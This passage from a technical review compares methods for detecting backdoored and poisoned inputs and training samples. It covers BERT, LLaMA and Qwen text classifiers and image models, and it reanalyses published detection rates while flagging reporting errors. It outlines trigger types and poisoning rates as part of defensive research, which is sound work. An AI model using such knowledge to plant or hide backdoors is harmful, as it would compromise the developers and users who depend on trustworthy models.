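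Because NAS ignores correlations, it needs only two numbers per neuron and no covariance matrix, so a small clean reference set harms it less. DAN had a higher AUROC than NAS in only three of the 16 combinations of dataset and attack that Yi and colleagues tested.

### Distances at selected layers

Hu and colleagues kept the Mahalanobis distance but changed almost everything around it. Their detector, MS, is the first stage of DUP, which then uses the flagged inputs to make the model unlearn the trigger. MS works as follows:

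1. At each layer, the user measures how well the features separate the classes of clean texts, and keeps the three layers with the best separation.
2. At each of these layers, the user estimates a single mean for all clean texts together and a covariance matrix with shrinkage.
3. For an incoming text, the user computes the Mahalanobis distance to that mean at the three layers and averages the distances.
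4. The user computes a second number that describes how the text's features change from layer to layer.
5. The user standardises both numbers and adds them with weights of 0.9 for the distance and 0.1 for the change between layers.

Separation in the first step is the Calinski–Harabasz score. For N texts in C classes, its usual formula is

CH = [B / (C − 1)] / [W / (N − C)]

W is the sum of squared distances between each text's features and the mean of its class. B is the sum of squared distances between each class mean and the overall mean, weighted by the number of texts in the class. The score is high when the classes are compact and far apart. It requires only clean texts, so it offers DAN users a way to choose layers when they cannot tell which ones will expose the trigger. However, a layer that separates positive from negative reviews does not necessarily separate poisoned from clean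 ones. Hu and colleagues justify the choice by experiment.

Because MS uses a single mean, it is less sensitive than DAN to anomalies that lie between classes. In the earlier example, clean positive reviews are around (0, 0) and clean negative ones around (4, 0), with a variance of 1 along the first number and 0.25 along the second. If the classes are equally common, the overall mean is (2, 0), and the variance along the first number rises to 1 + 2² = 5 because it now includes the gap between the classes. The suspicious review at (1, 1.5) still stands out, with a squared distance of 1/5 + 2.25/0.25 = 9.2, compared with 10 under DAN's definition. But a review at (2, 0), halfway between the classes, has a squared distance of 0, compared with 4 under DAN's definition.

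For the fourth step, the user takes the differences f₂(x) − f₁(x), f₃(x) − f₂(x) and so on, makes them the rows of a matrix, and computes its singular values s₁, s₂, …, in descending order. The number is

s₁ / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

Twelve layers give eleven differences. The ratio is 1 if they all point along the same line, and 1/11, or about 0.09, if they are equally long and at right angles to one another. Hu and colleagues expect a trigger to push the features in one dominant direction and so raise the ratio. They call this number a spectral signature, after Tran and colleagues' method, but that method compares many training samples at one layer. MS compares the layers for one text, so it can screen inputs as they arrive.

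### Results by attack

Hu and colleagues attacked BERT, BART (another pre-trained model from the same period), LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B. They used SST-2, Yelp and AG's News, a collection of news articles in four categories. Averaged over the twelve combinations of model and dataset, their AUROCs in percent are:

| Attack | DAN | NAS | MS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 81.2 | 93.3 | 97.9 |
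| Inserted sentence | 74.6 | 94.6 | 99.2 |
| Style | 89.8 | 95.9 | 97.6 |
| Syntax | 90.6 | 94.6 | 97.7 |

On average, DAN did better on style and syntax triggers, which Chen and colleagues had not tested, than on rare-word and sentence triggers, so these harder attacks do not explain its lower averages. DAN may have done better on them because rewriting a whole text changes many of its features at once, and a distance adds up all these changes.

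Results differed widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Against syntax triggers, DAN's AUROC was at least 99.89% for all four models on AG's News, but between 67.46% and 86.62% on SST-2. The next table gives AUROC and FAR, in percent, for three of the models on SST-2. The target false rejection rate (FRR) was 5%.

| Model and attack | DAN: AUROC, FAR | NAS: AUROC, FAR | MS: AUROC, FAR |
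|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare word | 90.97, 40.68 | 99.14, 0.32 | 100.00, 0.00 |
| BERT, inserted sentence | 57.96, 95.61 | 99.45, 0.00 | 99.98, 0.00 |
| BERT, style | 79.75, 64.25 | 81.91, 60.20 | 88.14, 32.13 |
| BERT, syntax | 77.19, 81.69 | 72.77, 91.67 | 90.34, 43.97 |
| LLaMA, rare word | 62.21, 88.82 | 87.62, 82.57 | 94.39, 32.13 |
| LLaMA, inserted sentence | 59.31, 89.69 | 93.30, 86.84 | 97.93, 1.10 |
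| LLaMA, style | 77.82, 66.34 | 97.65, 9.32 | 99.44, 0.00 |
| LLaMA, syntax | 70.73, 90.13 | 91.50, 78.18 | 92.94, 24.12 |
| Qwen, rare word | 64.66, 87.61 | 94.21, 83.22 | 98.29, 0.44 |
| Qwen, inserted sentence | 55.42, 98.03 | 96.75, 7.02 | 99.18, 0.00 |
| Qwen, style | 80.83, 61.40 | 98.03, 0.11 | 98.71, 0.22 |
| Qwen, syntax | 67.46, 95.50 | 91.09, 85.64 | 95.03, 13.05 |

On BERT, all three scores detect style and syntax triggers poorly. Even MS misses almost a third of the style-triggered sentences and 44% of the syntax-triggered ones. Some of these misses were harmless, however, since the style attack succeeded on only 81.69% of the test sentences. Hu and colleagues' rates appear to count all 912 triggered sentences, including the 167 that the model did not assign to the target class. MS missed 293 sentences. If all 167 harmless ones were among them, its FAR would be 126/745, or 17%,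 by Chen and colleagues' way of counting, which excludes them. DAN's would be at least 56%.

The table also includes cases where AUROC and FAR are both high. For rare words on Qwen, NAS has an AUROC of 94.21% but misses 83% of the triggered sentences. Allowing an FRR of 20%, as Yi and colleagues do, would probably catch many more of them, but it would also mean examining or repairing four times as many clean inputs.

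MS had the highest AUROC in 41 of the 48 combinations of model, dataset and attack. The exceptions included all four attacks on BERT with AG's News, where NAS scored highest against three and DAN against the syntax attack.

### Three-billion-parameter models as classifiers

LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B each have about three billion parameters, compared with 110 million for BERT. Both are generative language models, but Hu and colleagues trained them to classify texts, so the task is the same as in the earlier experiments.

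Across the three datasets, DAN's average AUROC was 79.3% on LLaMA and 80.2% on Qwen, compared with 85.8% on BERT and 91.0% on BART. On the two larger models, LLaMA and Qwen, NAS averaged 94.4% and 96.1%, and MS averaged 97.9% and 98.9%. Poisoned texts therefore still have abnormal features in these models, and the weak results are specific to DAN.

The shortage of clean data is a plausible reason. LLaMA-3.2-3B has 3,072 features per layer and Qwen-2.5-3B has 2,048, while SST-2 has fewer than 1,000 clean validation sentences, too few for an invertible covariance matrix without a remedy such as shrinkage. DAN's average AUROC rises with the number of validation texts, but the averages for NAS and MS do not follow the same order:

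| Dataset | Clean validation texts | DAN | NAS | MS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Under 1,000 | 73.89 | 92.12 | 96.85 |
| Yelp | 3,000 | 86.06 | 97.94 | 99.10 |
| AG's News | 12,000 | 92.20 | 93.67 | 98.43 |

The trend is even clearer for rare words and inserted sentences on the two larger models, where DAN's AUROC is 55% to 65% on SST-2, 65% to 76% on Yelp, and 86% to 88% on AG's News. The evidence is indirect, because the datasets also differ in other ways and Hu and colleagues do not state how many of the clean texts DAN received. They varied the size of the reference set for MS, which still worked well with 200 clean samples, but did not repeat the test with DAN.

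### The gap for rare words on BERT

In tests on BERT with rare words as triggers, Hu and colleagues found that DAN missed 40.68% of poisoned texts on SST-2, 37.64% on Yelp and 70.93% on AG's News. This is the result that conflicts most directly with the original paper. A shortage of clean data is a less convincing explanation here, because DAN did worst on AG's News, the dataset with the most clean texts.

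The different metrics do not explain the gap either. Chen and colleagues report an FAR of 0.00% at an FRR of 5.34% on SST-2. This means every poisoned sentence scored above at least 94.66% of the clean ones, so DAN's AUROC was at least 94.66%. Yi and colleagues' AUROC of 70.42% implies an FAR of at least 26% at an FRR of 5%, however the scores are distributed. The two re-runs also differ by about 20 percentage points, as Hu and colleagues report an AUROC of 90.97%.

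The papers document several differences in how the researchers planted the backdoor:

| | Original, 2022 | BadActs, 2024 | DUP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Trigger | A word chosen from "mb", "bb" and "mn" | Four rare words, at random positions | A rare word such as "cf", "mn" or "bb" |
| Training | 3 epochs | 5 epochs | 5 epochs |
| DAN's result on SST-2 | FAR 0.00% | AUROC 70.42% | AUROC 90.97%, FAR 40.68% |

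Any of these differences could affect the features. For instance, a model trained longer on twice as much poison might give the trigger more weight in its last layer, so that a smaller change in the features is enough to produce the target label. Several trigger words at varying positions might leave a less uniform anomaly than a single word. These explanations are conjecture, because none of the three papers changes one of these factors while holding the others fixed. The two re-runs used the same poisoning rate and number of epochs (passes through the training data), so those two factors can't explain the 20-point difference between them.

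Counting or excluding failed attacks makes no difference to the FAR here, because the rare-word attack succeeded on 100% of triggered sentences in both Chen and colleagues' and Hu and colleagues' BERT models. However, Chen and colleagues count only the clean sentences that the model labels positive, while Hu and colleagues' rates are consistent with counting all 1,821 clean test sentences. If clean negative sentences tend to have larger distances, including them raises the threshold, and more poisoned sentences go undetected. The effect could be considerable for sentences near the threshold, but neither paper measures it.

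The method of combining layers could not have produced FARs of 40.68% and 95.61% on models like the original ones. Hu and colleagues used public implementations of the rival methods and do not state which option they chose for DAN. They may have used the mean, as the example command in Chen and colleagues' code does, but in the original experiments the mean also caught every rare-word trigger and missed few inserted sentences.

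The original SST-2 experiments and Hu and colleagues' version probably used reference sets of the same size. Chen and colleagues list 1,000 validation sentences and Hu and colleagues list 800, and both figures fit the usual SST-2 split, which has 872. If the original experiments used that split, 80% of it is 698 sentences, not the 800 or so expected based on the rounded figure of 1,000. BERT has 768 features, so with 698 sentences the plain covariance matrix would have no inverse. The distances would then depend on how the software handles this case, for example by ignoring directions in which the reference sentences do not vary. Software differences could therefore give two groups different results from the same formula and data, which could contribute to the gap on SST-2, though not to the poor results on AG's News.

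### Evidence from the parts of MS

Hu and colleagues also tested versions of MS with parts removed or changed, and these tests offer the best clue to DAN's results on BERT. One version uses all layers instead of the best three. It is then close to a variant of DAN that Chen and colleagues had tested, the plain mean of the distances over all layers. The AUROCs on SST-2 are:

| Attack on BERT | DAN | MS with all layers | MS with three layers |
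|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 90.97 | 99.56 | 100.00 |
| Inserted sentence | 57.96 | 99.80 | 99.98 |
| Style | 79.75 | 84.84 | 88.14 |
| Syntax | 77.19 | 76.54 | 90.34 |

Poisoned texts with a word or sentence trigger were thus easy to recognise by their distance from clean texts on the same models where DAN did badly, so DAN's failure there cannot be due to a backdoor that leaves little trace in the features. The cause must lie in the remaining differences between the two scores, such as shrinkage, the single mean, normalisation and the way of combining layers, or in a mistake in running DAN. The change between layers is an unlikely cause, since removing it from MS with three layers lowered the AUROC on BERT by only 0.10 points for rare words and 0.01 for sentences.

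Hu and colleagues attribute MS's advantage over DAN to the selection of layers. This fits the results for syntax triggers on BERT, where using all layers is slightly worse than DAN and selecting three raises the AUROC by almost 14 points, and for rare-word triggers on BART, where selection raises it from 74.73% to 99.27%. But for word and sentence triggers on BERT, MS had nearly all of its advantage before any selection. For syntax triggers on LLaMA, the three selected layers did worse than the whole second half of the model, reaching 92.94% compared with 98.94%.

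Adding the measure of change between layers raised the AUROC from 85.71% to 99.27% in the test of rare words on BART. In the other eleven tests, it changed the AUROC by between −1.2 and +1.1 points.

Some of Hu and colleagues' results for DAN contain an error. In six of the 16 tests on AG's News, DAN has an FAR of 0% and an FRR of 100%, which means it flagged every text, clean or poisoned. Yet its AUROC in these tests is between 86.69% and 99.94%, so a usable threshold existed in at least the four with an AUROC above 99.8%. The error raises DAN's average FRR to 17.58%, compared with about 5.8% if the six tests are excluded. It affects the average FAR of 48.41% less. At an FRR of 5%, the four tests with the highest AUROCs could have had an FAR of at most about 2%, so a correct threshold in all six would put the average FAR between 48% and 53%.

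(Readers of the paper should also know that its appendix swaps the definitions of FAR and FRR. The tables follow the usual definitions, since the column labelled FRR is the one that stays close to the 5% the detectors aimed for.)

### Each new score won its own comparison

DAN performed best in the paper that introduced it, NAS in the BadActs paper, and MS in the DUP paper. In each case, the researchers who proposed the new score also tested the competing scores. This gave their own method certain advantages, though it does not mean they treated the others unfairly.

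Hu and colleagues tried several numbers of layers and several weights for MS on SST-2, using the same attacks as in their main results, and chose values that worked well, which a user without poisoned texts could not do. They ran the rival methods with fixed settings from public code. One rival, STRIP, had an average AUROC of 52.91%, hardly better than chance, although it had caught nearly all poisoned texts in several of Chen and colleagues' experiments. Hu and colleagues also used different settings for STRIP, making only five copies of each text and replacing half of the words, a much larger share than in the original experiments.

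The choice of attacks may also have favoured MS, the newer score. In all twelve of Hu and colleagues' tests of layers, the second half of the model was more informative than the first. This helps MS if the layers that best separate the clean classes are also late, which seems likely in a model trained to classify. But neither re-run included RIPPLES, layer-wise poisoning or embedding poisoning, which were easier to detect in early or middle layers than at the end in Chen and colleagues' BERT models. If MS selected the last three layers, it could miss many texts poisoned by RIPPLES that DAN would catch by taking the maximum over all layers.

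## Experiments on removing poisoned samples from training sets

DAN, NAS and MS check one text at a time, whereas detectors for training sets can look for groups of samples that do not belong to their class. Clean classes also contain natural groups, so the developer has to decide which groups, if any, an attacker created.

### Activation Clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed a simple method that needs no clean samples. The developer

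1. trains a model on the suspect data and records the activations of its last hidden layer for every training sample;
2. takes one class at a time and reduces each sample's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of one another;
3. divides the class into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres so that samples lie as close as possible to the nearer one;
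4. decides whether one of the clusters is poisoned.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned, the clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of the images into poisoned and clean. The same procedure applied to raw pixels sorted only 58.61% correctly, less than the 90% achieved by calling every image clean. In a test on text, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and relabelled them as negative. The clustering separated all of the altered reviews from the genuine negative ones.

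The fourth step is harder than it looks from these figures, because k-means splits every class into two clusters, whether or not the class is poisoned. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tried three ways to tell poisoned classes from clean ones.

The method that takes the least compute is to compare the sizes of the clusters. If 15% of a class is poisoned, one cluster should contain about 15% of that class's samples. Clean classes split more evenly, between 50/50 and 70/30.

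Another measure is the silhouette score, which shows how distinct the clusters are. A sample's silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the other cluster. The score is the average silhouette over all samples. Poisoned classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33 and clean classes between 0.07 and 0.11, so the ranges overlap slightly.

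The most reliable test was to train a new model without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the cluster's samples. A model that has never learned the trigger classifies a stop sign with a sticker as a stop sign, even if the sample is labeled "speed limit". The developer divides the number of samples that the new model assigns to their stated label by the number it assigns to the most common other class. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones. The test requires training another model, and it would probably miss a clean-label attack, because the poisoned samples in such an attack are correctly labeled.

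### Clean classes that split in two

Removing the smaller cluster from every class would discard 30% to 50% of a clean dataset. To avoid this, the detector in Tamang's (2026) medical imaging preprint, *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, flags the smaller cluster only if it contains at most 35% of the class.

Tamang tested this on CIFAR-10 and on PneumoniaMNIST, a two-class set of chest X-rays. The trigger was a small white square. The table also includes Spectral Signatures, which scores samples along the direction in which a class varies most. All figures are percentages, and each result is an average over five training runs.

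| Dataset | Training set poisoned | Target class poisoned | TPR of clustering | AUROC of Spectral Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1 | 4 | 99.6 | 98.6 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 5 | 16 | 99.8 | 94.0 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 10 | 28 | 99.5 | 89.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 9 | 91.6 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 33 | 96.0 | 81.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50 | 0.0 | 54.5 |

On unpoisoned X-rays, the guarded detector flagged nothing in any of the five runs. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it flagged nothing in three runs, but in the other two it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images. Tamang could not explain why otherwise identical runs differed. The guard therefore prevents most, but not all, false alarms on clean classes.

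The guard also prevents the detector from flagging poisoned images when they make up a large share of a class. At 10% poisoning on CIFAR-10, the attacker moves 5,000 images into a class that already has 5,000. If k-means separates the two groups correctly, each is half the class, which is too large to be flagged under the guard. The detector flagged no images, although the attack succeeded on 97.2% of triggered test images. With ten equally large classes, a guard of 35% would prevent flagging after a correct split whenever the attacker poisons more than about 5.4% of the training set.

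Tamang does not explain why Spectral Signatures fails at the same poisoning rate, but the method's scoring formula suggests a likely cause. The score is a squared distance from the class mean. When half of a class is poisoned, the mean lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups, so both groups get similar scores even if they are far apart. This explanation fits the steady fall in AUROC as the poisoned share of the class rises.

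In other cases the two groups may not form clusters at all. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that features separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel on CIFAR-10. However, SPECTRE detected most images with such triggers after whitening the features, so the poor separation comes partly from looking along the wrong directions in feature space.

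### SCAn, Beatrix and FLARE

Clean samples can show how much a class normally varies, which makes it easier to recognize an abnormal split. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, use them for this purpose in SCAn. They write the features of a sample in class t as

r = μₜ + e

where μₜ is the identity of the class and e is variation that follows the same distribution in every class. In face recognition, the identity is the person and the variation includes pose and expression. A poisoned class contains two identities, one for its genuine samples and one for the poisoned samples.

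SCAn estimates the covariance S of the variation from clean samples. It then fits each class in the training set first with one centre μ and then with two, and computes

J = ∑ [(r − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ) − (r − μₖ)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μₖ)]

where μₖ is the centre of the group to which it assigns the sample. Both terms are squared Mahalanobis distances, so J is the total reduction in distance from adding a second centre.

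Suppose there is one feature, with variance 1, and a class has samples at −1, 0, 1, 9, 10 and 11. The squared distances to a single centre at 5 add up to 154. With centres at 0 and 10, they add up to 4, so J is 150. A class with samples at −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 also fits two centres better than one, but its J is only 6. SCAn therefore flags a class only if its J is far above the median for all classes.

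Tang and colleagues usually used clean samples amounting to 10% of the dataset, but 0.3% was enough in one series of tests. Their assumption that all classes vary in the same way is plausible for faces and traffic signs, but less so for CIFAR-10, whose classes include both planes and frogs.

Beatrix also compares samples with clean ones of the same class, but it uses Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of activations occur together. Suppose half of a class's clean samples have activations (2, 0) and the other half (0, 2). A poisoned sample with activations (1, 1) lies at the class mean, so measuring its distance from the mean would miss it. But the product of its two activations is 1, while the product for every clean sample is 0. A Gram matrix contains this product and can therefore reveal the poisoned sample.

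FLARE needs no clean samples. According to Yang and colleagues, it collects activations from many layers and searches them for a subspace that distinguishes poisoned from clean samples. Using many layers in principle addresses the problem seen with BERT, where different attacks were visible at different layers.

### CUBE and word filters for text

For text, Cui and colleagues proposed CUBE, which clusters the hidden states of a model trained on the suspect data. It reduces each text's features to ten dimensions with UMAP, a method that keeps neighbouring points close together, then looks for dense groups with the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN. For each label, it keeps the largest cluster and removes everything else. It needs no clean samples, and HDBSCAN does not force a class into exactly two clusters as k-means does. But CUBE assumes that poisoned texts are a minority, and it discards any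 small group of legitimate texts that forms its own cluster.

Cui and colleagues compared CUBE with ONION, STRIP and RAP, which they adapted to training data, and with BKI, an earlier method for cleaning text datasets. BKI uses hidden features only to identify a trigger word, then removes the training texts that contain it. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) explains that BKI finds the word by analysing changes in the neurons of an LSTM, an older kind of text model.

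The comparison used BERT and SST-2, with 10% of the training set poisoned. After filtering, Cui and colleagues trained a classifier on the remaining texts and measured the attack success rate against it.

| Defence | Rare word | Inserted sentence | Syntax | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00 | 100.00 | 86.08 | 77.30 |
| ONION | 29.93 | 49.78 | 89.25 | 83.37 |
| BKI | 15.79 | 33.55 | 88.49 | 81.58 |
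| STRIP | 99.78 | 28.62 | 88.71 | 83.48 |
| RAP | 90.79 | 27.19 | 93.42 | 84.82 |
| CUBE | 15.90 | 24.01 | 45.61 | 22.43 |
| Perfect removal | 12.28 | 15.35 | 32.46 | 29.02 |

The last row is for a classifier trained only on the clean texts. Its rates are well above zero because a classifier without a backdoor also makes mistakes, especially when rewriting has changed what a text means. This row is therefore the right benchmark for a filter.

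BKI and CUBE did equally well against rare-word triggers, coming within four percentage points of perfect removal. CUBE also removed most of the backdoor's effect for syntax and style triggers, where the other four defences were no better than no defence. Models trained on data filtered by CUBE classified between 90.17% and 91.32% of clean sentences correctly, about the same as models trained without a defence.

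These 2022 results are from a small classifier. CUBE did much worse when *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) applied it to WebQA, a question-answering dataset, with the language model Vicuna-7B. Its clusters had negative silhouette scores, meaning they overlapped heavily, and it marked many clean samples as poisoned.

### How SCR finds a shared shift

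Yang and colleagues observe that ordinary differences between members of a class can be larger than the change a trigger makes. Their method, SCR, therefore first removes the part of each sample's features that a mixture of clean samples can reproduce, then looks for a pattern in what is left.

Let h be the features of a suspect image and h₁, …, hₘ those of the clean reference images of its stated class. SCR chooses weights α₁, …, αₘ that minimise

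‖h − ∑ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ ∑ αⱼ²

subject to the weights being at least 0 and adding up to 1. The second term, with a constant λ, discourages solutions that rely on very few references. The residual is

r = h − ∑ αⱼhⱼ

A large residual alone is weak evidence of poisoning, because the image may be an unusual but genuine member of the class. SCR therefore looks for a shift common to many residuals in the class. It models each class's residuals as a mixture of two Gaussians, one centred at 0 and the other at an unknown shift u, and estimates u and the fraction of samples that belong to the second Gaussian.

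An example with two features shows what each step adds. Suppose a class has two clean references at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the trigger raises the second feature by about 1.5. Leaving out the λ term, SCR computes:

| Image | Features | Distance from class mean | Residual | Length of residual | Score along the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean | (3.8, 0.2) | 1.8 | (0, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
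| Unusual clean | (6, 0) | 4.0 | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 0 |
| Poisoned | (2.5, 1.5) | 1.6 | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The poisoned image is the closest of the three to the class mean. Its residual is longer than the ordinary clean image's but shorter than the unusual one's. If other poisoned images have residuals near (0, 1.5), the estimated shift points along the second feature, and only the poisoned image scores high in that direction.

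SCR can fit a shift to any class, so it also needs a way to leave clean classes alone. It measures the strength of each class's shift as U = ‖u‖/√d, where d is the number of features, and computes

Z = (U − median of U) / MAD

where MAD is the median absolute deviation of U across classes. Only classes with a Z above 10 go on to the final step. In those classes, SCR projects each residual onto the direction of u and flags the images whose projections exceed a threshold set on clean references. With 30 references, the threshold is about 2.5 standard deviations above their mean, which should flag about 1% of clean images if the scores are Gaussian.

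When Yang and colleagues ran SCR on the original, unpoisoned datasets, no class passed the screening, so it removed nothing. But the screening assumes a single target class. If an attacker targeted many classes, the median would rise and the poisoned classes might no longer stand out. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

### Comparison of nine detectors

In their preprint, Yang and colleagues compared SCR with eight other detectors. They tested 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). They used a ResNet-18, a common image network, and averaged each result over ten runs.

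Four of the detectors have not been described yet. PSBD measures how predictions change when random neurons are switched off. AGPD uses the gradients of activations. CT mixes deliberately mislabelled clean images into training, so that the model fits clean data poorly but can still fit the poisoned samples. SAM-Beatrix applies Beatrix to a model trained in a way that strengthens the activations linked to the backdoor.

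The table gives the average TPR and FPR in percent, with equal weight for every attack.

| Detector | Clean samples | CIFAR-10: TPR, FPR | CIFAR-100: TPR, FPR | Tiny ImageNet: TPR, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSBD | Yes | 74.07, 19.94 | 54.76, 2.46 | 53.02, 4.08 |
| SCAn | Yes | 39.99, 0.00 | 65.91, 0.00 | 65.73, 0.00 |
| Beatrix | Yes | 81.17, 3.88 | 37.40, 3.73 | 53.73, 10.55 |
| FLARE | No | 41.25, 10.25 | 52.69, 1.08 | 33.26, 0.25 |
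| AGPD | Yes | 71.19, 4.08 | 43.32, 0.18 | 63.93, 15.77 |
| CT | Yes | 80.27, 2.84 | 61.95, 1.31 | 87.00, 1.23 |
| SPECTRE | No | 85.95, 3.09 | 65.58, 0.59 | 66.13, 0.29 |
| SAM-Beatrix | Yes | 83.17, 5.01 | 68.82, 5.05 | 77.82, 5.04 |
| SCR | Yes | 99.71, 1.96 | 99.87, 0.43 | 99.81, 0.23 |

SCR found at least 98% of the poisoned images in each of the 30 tests. Each of the other detectors missed more than 20% in at least one test on every dataset.

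Some detectors catch most of the poisoned samples in some tests and very few in others, which their averages don't show. FLARE found at least 88% of the poisoned images in 13 tests and at most 7% in the other 17. Against SSBA, an attack with a different invisible trigger for each image, it flagged 49.66% of the clean CIFAR-10 images but only 0.88% of the poisoned ones. It may have mistaken a group of clean images for the poisoned group.

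SCAn identified the poisoned class in 17 tests and then found at least 90% of the poisoned images with almost no false alarms. It failed to identify the class in the other 13, which count as a TPR of 0 in the averages. The failures include the TaCT attack on all three datasets, although Tang and colleagues had developed SCAn to detect TaCT. A shortage of clean data may have contributed. Yang and colleagues used 30 clean images per class, or 300 for CIFAR-10, while Tang and colleagues used 1,000 in one of their experiments on that dataset. ResNet-18 has at least 512 features at its last hidden layer, so a covariance matrix estimated from 300 images would have no inverse without some correction.

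Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE an unusual advantage by supplying the target class and the number of poisoned images. Based on the published rates, it apparently then removed exactly that number of images, so for every poisoned image it missed, it removed a clean one. It might have caught more poisoned images if it had been allowed to remove more images in total.

A misplaced decimal point also appears to have inflated SPECTRE's average FPR on CIFAR-10. For COMBAT, a clean-label attack, the preprint gives a TPR of 37.52% and an FPR of 32.90%. SPECTRE therefore missed 1,562 of the 2,500 poisoned images. If it wrongly removed the same number of clean images, as it did in the other tests, the FPR was 3.29%. The average would then be about 0.62%, not 3.09%.

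The 30 clean images per class that SCR needs add up to 3,000 trusted images for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, or 6% of the size of each training set. Performance fell with very small reference sets. The choice of network mattered less, and the average TPR stayed above 98.9% on every dataset with three other architectures.

### Direction compared with distance

Yang and colleagues also tested versions of SCR with parts replaced. One version is relevant to DAN because it replaces the score along the shared direction with the length of the residual, which is a distance. The table gives TPR and FPR in percent.

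| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCR | 99.71, 1.96 | 99.87, 0.43 | 99.81, 0.23 |
| Length instead of direction | 70.23, 0.72 | 15.97, 0.02 | 25.48, 0.03 |
| Class mean instead of reconstruction | 90.51, 0.58 | 77.48, 0.01 | 44.44, 0.04 |
| No class screening | 99.81, 47.07 | 99.87, 56.22 | 99.81, 63.03 |

Using the residual's length cuts detection from above 99% to 70.23%, 15.97% and 25.48%. This fits the theoretical argument that a known direction is more informative than a distance, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret. The length version raised about a third as many false alarms on CIFAR-10 and a twentieth as many on CIFAR-100, so its threshold was in effect much stricter, and a looser one would have caught more poisoned images. Yang and colleagues do not give AUROCs or compare the two versions at the same FPR. The test also does not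 show how well DAN's distance would have done, because the length of a residual weights all directions equally, whereas DAN divides each deviation by the clean variance in that direction.

Comparing each image with its class mean works worse than reconstructing it, especially on Tiny ImageNet. Comparing it with only the nearest clean reference is worse still, with a TPR of 18.13% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on the other two datasets.

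Without class screening, SCR flags about half of all clean images, although its threshold should flag only about 1%. Yang and colleagues explain that this happens because SCR fits the direction to the same images it then scores. Even in a clean class, it finds some direction in which those images happen to be spread out, and they score higher along it than independent reference images do. Screening prevents this error in clean classes, but the threshold may be just as unreliable in the poisoned class.

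### How many clean images the developer loses

In the CIFAR-10 test with a patch as the trigger, 500 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned. SCR had a TPR of 98.2% and an FPR of 1.02%, so the numbers were:

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 491 | 9 | 500 |
| Clean | 505 | 48,995 | 49,500 |

Slightly more than half of the images that SCR removed were clean. If its removal rates for poisoned and clean images were unchanged, 84% of the removed images would be poisoned in a dataset with 5% poisoned images, but only 9% would be in a dataset with 0.1%.

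SCR removes images only from classes that pass the screening, so losing 1% of the clean images overall can mean losing a much larger share of one class. If only the target class passed, all 505 removed images came from its 5,000 clean images, about a tenth of them. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, each class has only 500 training images. The average FPRs of 0.43% and 0.23% correspond to more than 200 clean images per attack, or over 40% of one class. For TaCT on Tiny ImageNet, the FPR of 0.56% corresponds to about 560 images, more than the target class contains, so SCR must have removed images from other classes as well.

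### Retraining on the remaining data

To test whether the remaining poisoned images or the lost clean images matter, Yang and colleagues trained new models on the images SCR kept. They compared these with models trained after removing exactly the poisoned images ("perfect removal"), after removing the same number of images per class at random, and on the original unpoisoned dataset. Each cell gives the accuracy on all clean test images and on those of the target class, followed by the attack success rate, in percent.

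| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 94.58, 92.55, 93.56 | 74.34, 74.78, 66.52 | 62.87, 67.56, 59.59 |
| SCR | 94.61, 92.95, 0.54 | 74.75, 86.33, 0.08 | 63.11, 85.78, 0.12 |
| Perfect removal | 94.87, 95.26, 1.11 | 74.62, 89.89, 0.20 | 62.98, 88.22, 1.12 |
| Original clean data | 94.97, 92.80, n/a | 74.54, 87.00, n/a | 62.96, 82.00, n/a |

The few poisoned images that SCR missed were not enough to plant the backdoor. If the averages cover all the attacks in the main comparison, no single attack can have succeeded more than 6.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 or 1.1% on the other two datasets. Attack success rates after SCR are lower than after perfect removal, probably because a model trained on fewer images of the target class predicts that class less often, including by mistake.

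Overall accuracy hardly changes, but accuracy on the target class is between 2.3 and 3.6 percentage points lower than after perfect removal because SCR also discarded clean images. The comparison with the original clean data is less informative. On Tiny ImageNet, target-class accuracy appears to be 6 points higher after perfect removal than with the original data, although the two training sets are almost the same. The test set has only 50 images per class, so a 6-point difference corresponds to three images.

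A developer can sometimes repair a model without retraining it from scratch. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues gave the poisoned MNIST images their correct labels and continued training the backdoored model on them. This took 14 passes through the relabelled images, compared with 80 through the full dataset for a new model. On a test set of clean and poisoned images, the error rate for each digit fell from between 31% and 36% to at most 1.6%. Relabelling requires the developer to know each image's true class, and it cannot repair a model backdoored by a clean-label attack.

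## Tests against attackers who know the detector

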